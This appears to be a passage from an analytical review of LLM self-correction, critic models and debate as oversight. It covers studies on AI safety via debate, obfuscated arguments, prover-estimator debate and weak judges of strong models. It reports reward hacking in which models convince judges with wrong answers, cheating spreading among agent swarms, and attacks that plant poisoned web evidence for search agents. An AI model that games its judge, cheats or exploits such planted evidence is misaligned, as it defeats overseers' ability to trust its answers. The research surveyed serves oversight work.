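The loop did well on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. With GPT-4, raters preferred the revised reply in a conversation 74.6 per cent of the time. When the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 per cent. A model can detect that it left out a required word by rereading its sentence.

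On mathematics problems, the loop barely improved accuracy. GPT-4 rose from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent and ChatGPT from 74.8 to 75.0, while GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of its answers, although a quarter of them were wrong. Madaan and colleagues found that the gain rose to more than 5 points if an outside source told the model when its answer was wrong.

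Much of the early optimism about self-correction came from results that depended on outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model revised only while its answer was wrong, so a right answer could never turn wrong. This made the harmful flip rate zero by construction, and accuracy could not fall.

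If a model is told which of its answers are wrong, even guessing can look like self-correction. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and whenever it is told that an answer is wrong, it picks at random from the options it hasn't tried. It will have about 87 right after one round, about 93 after two, and all 100 after three. When Huang and colleagues made models decide for themselves whether to keep or change an answer, the gains disappeared, and accuracy sometimes fell. The models were now also reviewing their right answers, and could change them to wrong ones.

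Someone who uses the loop on a real question doesn't know the correct answer, so the council can't run the critique only on wrong estimates.

Later work traced the weakness of self-correction mainly to models' difficulty in finding their errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reports that models could often correct a mistake once told where it was. A small classifier trained on other kinds of task located mistakes better than a prompted large model did. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when models receive reliable external feedback or have had large-scale training for it.

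### Newer models, with both kinds of change counted

Reasoning models have had training of roughly that kind. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured a "blind spot", the tendency to miss an error in one's own output while correcting the same error in someone else's. The blind spot was large in ordinary models but small or even reversed in reasoning models. Ordinary models seem to have much of the ability to correct their own errors but not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 0.567 to 0.902, about level with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 0.908. Every item in that test contained an error, however, so the result doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

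Three studies from 2026 do count both kinds of change. *AhaPro* (2026) tracked the answers reasoning models considered while solving Chinese picture puzzles, and compared the first answer a model preferred with its final one. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) did much the same for a model that answers questions about audio recordings, using responses in which it stopped to check itself with a phrase such as "Let me listen again". Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, instead prompted five models to review finished answers. They give each kind of change as a share of all questions, which the table converts into harmful flip rates and beneficial revision rates.

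| Study, model and task | Second look | Right at first | Harmful flip rate | Beneficial revision rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AhaPro*: Qwen 3.8 Max, picture puzzles | Spontaneous | 50% | 6% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| *Long Listening Thoughts*: audio questions | Spontaneous | 64% | 8% | 24% | +3.8 |
| Stav and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | Prompted | 76% | 0% | 74% | +17.9 |
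| Same study: Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning | Prompted | 81% | 0.5% | 9% | +1.4 |
| Same study: Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | Prompted | 35% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Same study: Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level exam | Prompted | 34% | 27% | 16% | +1.2 |
| Same study: Claude Haiku 4.5, same exam | Prompted | 11% | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |

These results are better than those from 2023, but very different behaviour produced the positive numbers in the last column. On the expert-level exam, Claude Haiku abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers, and its accuracy still rose. It had so few right answers at the start that changing its answers in almost any way would have done little harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose on that exam because it corrected 17 answers and spoiled 15. Neither result suggests that the model could tell which of its answers were wrong.

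On the logic formulas, by contrast, a second look removed an average of about two thirds of the errors across all five models and made very few right answers wrong. The task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, which is hard to do but easy to check. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each part of a reasoning benchmark, and the gains from self-correction rose with that rating (a rank correlation of 0.65). The council's question would get a low rating, since one cannot tell from a probability of 30 per cent whether it is right.

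None of the three studies includes an equal-compute baseline, so some of the gains might come from the extra computation alone.

### Critics that have to find something

Asking a model to criticise its answer suggests that the answer has a fault. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models without long reasoning on questions in materials science, and self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6 per cent of the cases where the answer got worse, the model had found a problem that did not exist. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where most first answers were right. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku changed its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

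The wording of the request seems to matter a good deal. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of its 20 correct answers on questions about cause and effect, while several weaker models abandoned none. Further tests indicated that the flips came from telling the model it had been wrong, not from the content of the critique. A critique of the reasoning without that hint flipped no correct answers. The sample was only 20 correct answers per model, but the finding matches what happened when Dutta and Moharir challenged judges' verdicts.

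*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) studied AI systems that review scientific papers. A version that rechecked its own objections and withdrew weak ones listed 4.7 fewer concerns per paper, while its coverage of the real issues hardly changed (−0.3 percentage points). A control that only generated criticism, with about the same number of calls and output tokens, made more than twice as many unjustified major complaints. This is one of the few equal-compute comparisons in the field, and it favours making the critic defend or drop each objection.

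A critic with a fixed side can still be useful if the judge has a known bias. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) added an AI defence lawyer to a system that predicted guilty verdicts too often in criminal cases. The lawyer reduced the rate of false guilty verdicts from 38.8 to 23.2 per cent. When a general-purpose critic replaced the lawyer, the rate was 56.4 per cent, so general criticism did not correct the bias.

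But the lawyer argued for innocence whatever the facts were. When the researchers removed either the structured summary of facts or the fixed steps of legal reasoning, the system acquitted far too often, with false acquittal rates of 62.4 and 68.0 per cent respectively. Adding the lawyer to a model that already had specialised training raised that rate to 99.6 per cent. The paper describes the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts fairer rather than sharper. It moves all verdicts towards acquittal, which helps only if they were too far towards conviction by about the same amount. The council doesn't know which way its model's judgments about dead fish are biased, so it would have to guess which side to give a lawyer.

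### A different model or a clean context

The critic's blind spots are a separate problem from its eagerness. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the general finding that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge won't gain it by rereading its own answer.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three critics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones. The reviewer was either the same model, a model from a different family (gpt-oss-20b), or a small Llama model that could solve almost none of the problems.

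| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| Different family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Weak model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The same-model reviewer caught more errors, but its rejections meant much less. It rejected 85 per cent of wrong answers and 35 per cent of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so an answer it rejected had a 69 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 48 per cent before the review. For the reviewer from a different family, the ratio was about 29 and the chance 96 per cent. (That ratio depends on a single mistaken rejection, so it could easily be much lower.)

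Self-review also did less harm than it could have, because the first model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, the final score would have been 43. A model that followed the same critic more often would therefore have done worse, and counting only the spoiled answers could make the critic look better than it was.

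Tanveer describes the study as a pilot. The gap between final scores of 58 and 64 is not statistically significant (p = 0.238). The better reviewer also used more tokens and may be better at olympiad problems, so its different origin may not be what helped. The weak model's failure suggests that a different origin alone is not enough.

Another option is to have the same model review its answer without access to the session in which it wrote it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real; a perfect score is 100 per cent. A review in a fresh session, given only the finished text, scored 28.6 per cent. A second review in the session that had produced the text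 scored significantly lower, at 21.7 per cent.

However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1, and the fresh session did not score significantly better. Song had first reported that it did, but withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified. The remaining results are evidence only against asking the same session to review twice. All the reviews were poor, since even the fresh session found only 27 per cent of the planted errors.

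### When the critic reads the same misleading material

A different model with a clean context will still be misled if what it reads is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports an accidental example from a research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for records from 1920, the search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched and the tool could fetch only 20. An assistant reading this might tell the user that the archive held 20 such documents.

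Jeffries gave 30 false answers of this kind to three verifiers from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the verifiers saw the faulty tool output, they accepted the false answers all 90 times. When they saw output that stated the limits of the search, they rejected them all 90 times. The verifiers could recognise the mistake, but in the first case nothing they had read contradicted the false answers.

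The verifiers' judgments also depended on the question they were asked. A further test used 46 false answers that models had actually written. The verifiers judged either whether an answer was supported or whether it was correct, with or without the missing facts.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
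| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The cause here was a badly worded message rather than an attempt to deceive, but the factory owner's nine clean water samples out of forty could lead to the same kind of error. If he presents them as "the water tests", a second model from another company will find that the first model's conclusion follows from the file. The council would need to give the critic the sampling log and ask whether the conclusion is correct, instead of whether the file supports it.

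### Tests with deliberate deception

A few experiments include a critic while something is misleading the judge. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer a multiple-choice question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 63.9 per cent of their initially correct answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 52.7 per cent of their initially wrong ones.

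A final step that asked the models to reflect on the conversation and revise if necessary reduced the first figure to 41.2 per cent. In an experiment with only misleading peers, this would have looked like a successful defence, but the step also reduced beneficial revision to 33.4 per cent. Both rates fell by a little over a third, so there was no sign that reflection helped the models tell good advice from bad. Qu and colleagues found that it mostly made models return to their first answer. The models had between seven and nine billion parameters, far from the current frontier, and had little to reflect on because the peers offered no arguments.

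Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a separate critic, called a verifier here. Three copies of a model discussed a question, and one of them had read a passage written to support a wrong answer. Before the copies voted, the verifier listed the unsupported claims in the discussion. It changed between 2 and 25 per cent of the final answers, depending on the model and task, but never raised accuracy. On moral questions, it lowered the accuracy of two of the three models by 7 and 8 percentage points. Becker and colleagues think the verifier came too late, after the copies had stated their solutions.

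A single sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better and did not have to be generated. Under voting, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three copies had read the false passage. The researchers also tested the warning with true passages, which many such experiments omit. Accuracy then changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. With fewer than 200 questions per task, however, the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points.

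A critic can also make a deception more convincing. *VisualMontage* (2026) tested attacks that arranged genuine images in a sequence to suggest something false. One model judged the claim, and a second reviewed its verdict using the same images. The review reduced the number of successful attacks, but about a third still succeeded in the best review setup. In one set of tests, the reviewer accepted 42 per cent of the false claims that the first model had correctly rejected. Showing the reviewer the first model's confidence and reasons slightly reduced the number of successful attacks, but raised the share of false claims accepted with high confidence from 31 to 68 per cent. The reviewer seems to have treated the first model's explanation as independent confirmation, although both models had seen the same images.

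Tools that look up facts help when a model uses them properly. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested search agents on a web containing planted pages that recommended a particular answer. A defensive prompt raised the rate at which agents carried out what the paper counts as strict verification from about 2 to 17 per cent, so most agents still never checked strictly. Among agents that first believed the planted evidence and then verified it strictly, 81.8 per cent recovered from the simplest kind of planting and 66.7 per cent from the more sophisticated kinds. These two percentages may come from small samples, so the difference between them is tentative.

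An attacker can also plant evidence for the critic to find. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attack that predicts how a fact-checking system will split a claim into parts and prepares false evidence for each part. The council is safer with a source the owner can't reach, such as the frozen fish, than with a general web search, which he could have prepared for.

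Checking facts also can't stop a manipulator who tells the truth. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model can give a single true qualification so much weight that it reverses a correct decision. The owner might add, accurately, that the council's laboratory had once mislabelled a sample. The paper suggests that a verifier should check separately whether the source supports the new statement and whether the full evidence supports the changed conclusion. The verifier would compare the old and new conclusions on equal terms, so that it could still accept a justified revision. This proposal is untested, but it gives the critic a narrower task than finding fault. In the owner's case, the critic would have to say which of the council's samples the old mistake affects and how much that should change the estimate.

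## Debate between models

In a debate, each side can reply to the other, whereas a critic usually speaks once and gets no reply, so a bad objection can go unchallenged. Researchers use the word "debate" for two different arrangements. In cooperative debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, ideally until they agree. In adversarial debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge chooses between them.

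### One round of each

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for cooperative debate. Three copies of ChatGPT answered a question separately. Each copy then received the other two answers and a request to update its own, using them as advice. After two rounds the copies had usually settled on one answer, which became the verdict.

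In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another gave the right total, 595. The first copy reworked the problem and got 560. On its next turn, it wrote that it agreed with the other copy and answered 595, without doing any arithmetic. This answer was right, but the copy could have adopted a wrong one in the same way.

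With debate, accuracy rose from 67 per cent for a single copy to 82 per cent on sums with six two-digit numbers, and from 77 to 85 per cent on school mathematics. A majority vote among three copies, which takes less computation, reached 69 per cent on the sums and 81 per cent on school mathematics, where debate's gain over voting was within the margin of error. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), recent work suggests that such gains are unstable and often come more from pooling the answers than from the discussion.

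In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed an adversarial form of structured deliberation. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. Afterwards, a human judge picks one winner, the model that gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one model might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, which both sides have pushed as far as they can, rather than a full comparison of the two places.

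In the fish case, one model would argue that the factory killed the fish and another that the hot spell did, both quoting from the twenty documents. The council, or a third model, would read the exchange and decide. A two-sided debate leaves out the fertiliser, so the council would need another debate or a third side.

### Agreement as a weak point

Du and colleagues described their models as relatively "agreeable" and found that prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

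*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured how often models adopt another model's answer without seeing any reasons for it. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions alone, and the researchers excluded cases in which an agent changed its answer because it was asked to reconsider. In 29.3 per cent of the remaining cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing only which option the other had chosen. When one of the other agents was right, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones, after adjusting for how much support the agent's first answer had. But a manipulator who controls one agent can state an answer without reasons as easily as an honest agent can.

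Majorities make this worse. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 per cent of the time, and whether a debate succeeded depended on whether the agents could overturn a wrong consensus. When they can't, the debate may end in unanimous agreement on the wrong answer, a risk that *From Debate to Decision* (2026) links to models' tendency to please. The council would then also lose the initial disagreement that would have shown the question was hard.

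Telling agents to prioritise correct answers doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents promised a payoff for each correct answer did not abandon correct answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often. Giving more weight to confident answers may also make results worse, according to *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), because a model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is right.

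*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on which judges change their verdicts. The study used panels of three or seven AI judges, with some prompted to hold a true belief about a topic and the others a false one. The judges read an argument between two other models, gave a verdict, and then discussed it for three rounds. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their verdicts 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent.

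| Panel | Outnumbered judge drops a right answer | Outnumbered judge drops a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When the judges were all copies of one model, wrong majorities changed the minds of correct judges more often than correct majorities changed the minds of wrong ones. In panels of different models, correct majorities were the more persuasive. This difference was clear with seven judges but may have been due to chance with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent, while forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

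These results are less general than they look. Some of the stubbornness may have been obedience to a prompt, as in the simulated forum of Lin and colleagues. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personal background, which may have contributed to the result. Still, the cheapest way to run a council of models that confer, using copies of one model that must agree, did worst.

*Persuasion from Within* (2026) studies a debate among four agents. One is prompted to act as a malicious insider, one is prompted to be suggestible, and two are neutral. Each agent sees the options the others chose and their arguments of up to three sentences. If the insider persuades just the suggestible agent, each neutral agent sees a majority of the other three backing the wrong answer.

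Cheating can spread between agents in a similar way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs spreading through a library that agents shared. Both are evidence about how agents act rather than how they judge a question.

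### Why lying might be the harder job

The case for adversarial debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole account consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge.

Suppose the factory's log has 1,024 hourly discharge readings that add up to 500 litres, and the owner's model gives the total as 300. The opposing model can then require it to give a total for each half of the log. If those add up to 300, at least one of them is false. The opponent picks a half with a false total and repeats the step, and after ten halvings a single reading remains, which the judge can look up. The judge never has to add more than two numbers at a time. The method would find no error if the owner's model had given the true total, because all of its subtotals would be true as well. Irving and colleagues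 use the same method to settle how many prime numbers lie below a given limit.

They also put the idea in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question q after hearing a statement x in its favour and a reply y. With one exchange, the answer stands if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

meaning that there is some statement the judge still accepts whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns and perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Without the debaters, the same judge could settle only questions with quickly checkable answers.

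Perfect play is a strong assumption. If the opponent is too weak to find the false half, the lie goes undetected. The judge also has to be able to follow the exchange as far as the disputed point, and the evidence at the end has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues compare a debate without such evidence to arguing over a coin toss when nobody reveals the coin. In their one experiment, debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six pixels in all, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake any. If the owner had forged all 1,024 readings, every subtotal would match the log and his model would win.

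The proposal also treated debate as a way to train models. They would play the game many times, learn that lying loses, and could then answer questions without a debate. If a council rents two models and tells them to argue, the models won't necessarily have had this training, so nothing guarantees that either will play well.

Arguments for true answers seem to be little more persuasive than arguments for false ones when nobody argues the other side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true and false answers. Both kinds of argument worked equally well on people who were unsure. Arguments for false answers were relatively less successful only when the person was already confident of the true answer, but 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. If adversarial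 debate protects a judge, it must do so mostly because an opponent argues back.

### One adviser alone

Experiments measure the effect of having an opponent by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it but hears nobody else. The factory's owner is a consultant, since he would argue for a low estimate whatever killed the fish. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 per cent.

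*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers. The exchange lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. A tool marked a quotation as verified if its words appeared in the story.

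| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story got 92.5 per cent right, so debate closed much but not all of the gap.

Khan and colleagues' results are probably the best evidence that adversarial debate helps against selective true evidence, although they did not describe them that way. A consultant assigned the wrong answer could argue for it with genuine quotations from a story, chosen to mislead. Model judges facing a consultant did barely better than if they had believed everything it said. Adding an opponent with access to the same story raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points.

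Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate when a consultant argued unopposed, but more accurate when debaters on both sides used it, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. A more persuasive advocate therefore helps a manipulator when nobody replies, but may backfire against an equally skilled opponent.

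Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and it or one of three weaker models judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than when it answered unaided. On text questions without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

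When the judge could read the article, doing so worked better than any debate about it. A council with only twenty documents should probably give them all to the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 84 per cent of the text questions without an article, so a judge who always believed it would have done well. But the judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they followed its wrong choices much less often and its right ones slightly less often. The council therefore gains more from an opponent when its adviser misleads it more often.

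### Newer debaters and judges

The models in those experiments are more than two years old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used more recent ones on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also gave its view and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

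Three of the five pairs of debater and judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone. The pair with Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge gained 15.7 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and the pair with Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge gained 14.0. The other two pairs, both with smaller open models, gained nothing. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as without the critic.

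The two groups differed in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in whether the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judges did much less checking once a critic had given its view, and cited the critic's disagreement as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a council could test both conditions on past cases before relying on a debate.

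Rebuttals made no measurable difference in this experiment. A single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation, and Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. At inference time, an adversarial debate may therefore be little better than one good critic and a judge who checks its claims. However, Elasky and colleagues did not tell any model to lie, and a judge can check a program far more easily than an estimate about fish deaths.

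Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with one copy assigned a false claim. Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, among people who read a debate alone, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a lone consultant.

The gain is less impressive than it sounds. The figures correspond to 53 right answers out of 92 after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. People had started below 50 per cent, so random answers would also have been an improvement. A further group, who read the debates before discussing them, rose from 52 to 63 per cent, and the two groups together did clearly better than chance. The comparison with consultancy is less certain, because the gap between 53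 out of 92 with debate and 39 out of 80 with consultancy could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges without giving them any prior belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
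| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |

The five changes average almost exactly zero, and only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant. These judges already answered most questions correctly, so debate could change far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an assigned debate always gives the wrong answer a capable advocate. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

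When prompts gave Claude Sonnet 4 a belief before it judged a debate, the debate strengthened that belief, whether it was true or false. The model's accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Some other models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent when it started with a false belief.

A debater can also win on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind the matrix protocol) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side padded its argument, added jargon, reasoned fallaciously, or leaned on information the judge had heard first. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).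 The researchers kept only the debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired on none, so tricks that weren't selected this way might have a smaller effect.

People were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. More worryingly, the two figures average little better than a coin toss. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rest, although the physical evidence may have been clearer in the stories they read.

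One experiment has tested debate as Irving and colleagues intended it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. When trained only to solve problems, the model learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. When it also learned to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there for much longer. Training with the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

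That result required a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think this probably happens unless something restricts the players. A 150-word limit prevented it but also left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. The council could impose the same limit on rented models at no cost.

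### Flaws that nobody can find

The halving method depends on the opponent knowing which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that in debates between people the opponent often did not know. A dishonest debater could build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge, has prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater has a quick test that proves it does. The dishonest one claims there is no such factor below some number X and none above it either. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without at least narrowing down where the factors lie. They doubt that this trick would defeat a debate, since a judge might see that the honest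 proof is much easier to check. But they could construct similar arguments, harder to tell from honest ones, for every physics question they had been studying.

In the fish case, the owner's model might present a calculation of water movement in the river, with 400 plausible steps, to show that the discharge never reached the fish. The opposing model has test results from the frozen fish that show the conclusion is wrong, but it can't find the error. If one step is false and the judge has time to check five, the chance of finding it is 1.25 per cent. The opponent can only claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent would claim the same about a sound calculation, so the judge couldn't tell the two situations apart.

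*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw in an argument. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

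An estimator that is sure one of the 400 steps is false, but has no idea which, would give each step a 399/400, or 99.75 per cent, probability of being true. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably pick a probability that is wrong, so on average it gains nothing by challenging one. The 400 chances of error, at 0.25 per cent each, add up to 100 per cent, so these probabilities are consistent with the argument certainly failing, and the estimator wins without having found the mistake.

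A dishonest estimator could give the same 99.75 per cent to every step of a *sound* calculation. The honest prover would have to convince a judge that the right figure is 100 per cent, a distinction too fine for human judgment. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. The protocol rejects sound but unstable arguments along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability.

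The guarantees also assume that human judgment is accurate on the small questions at the end and that the players have already learned to play the game well, and the honest estimator may need somewhat more computing power than the prover. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which came from how the first version defined stability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what someone would have to show before relying on debate to train a safe system, also assumes stability and good human input. The detective stories give some reason to doubt that the human input will be good.

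Redundancy can make an argument more stable. If a conclusion depends on the majority of nine independent water tests, each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time, and a small doubt about each test makes little difference. But if all nine tests used the same bottle of water, and so are right or wrong together, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone outside the field, raises this problem for the 2025 version of the protocol, in which one way of achieving stability assumes independent evidence for each step. Its designers had already acknowledged that the debate itself can't verify independence. The council would still have to trace where each test came from, as it would with a matrix.

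Barnes was impressed by the formal work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) introduced the protocol. But she replied that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Her caution seems right to me, since many of the arguments a council hears will be long and delicate, and the protocol protects it from false arguments of this kind by rejecting sound ones too.

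### Matching the design to the manipulator

Cooperative debate can catch honest mistakes, such as a copy misreading the number of rubies. It offers little protection from someone trying to get a particular answer. Pressure works even without evidence, because agents change their answers after seeing a choice given without reasons. Selected or forged evidence also works if all the agents read the same file, because none of them has a reason to look for what is missing. If the council uses debate at all, it should use different models, keep their first answers and not require them to agree.

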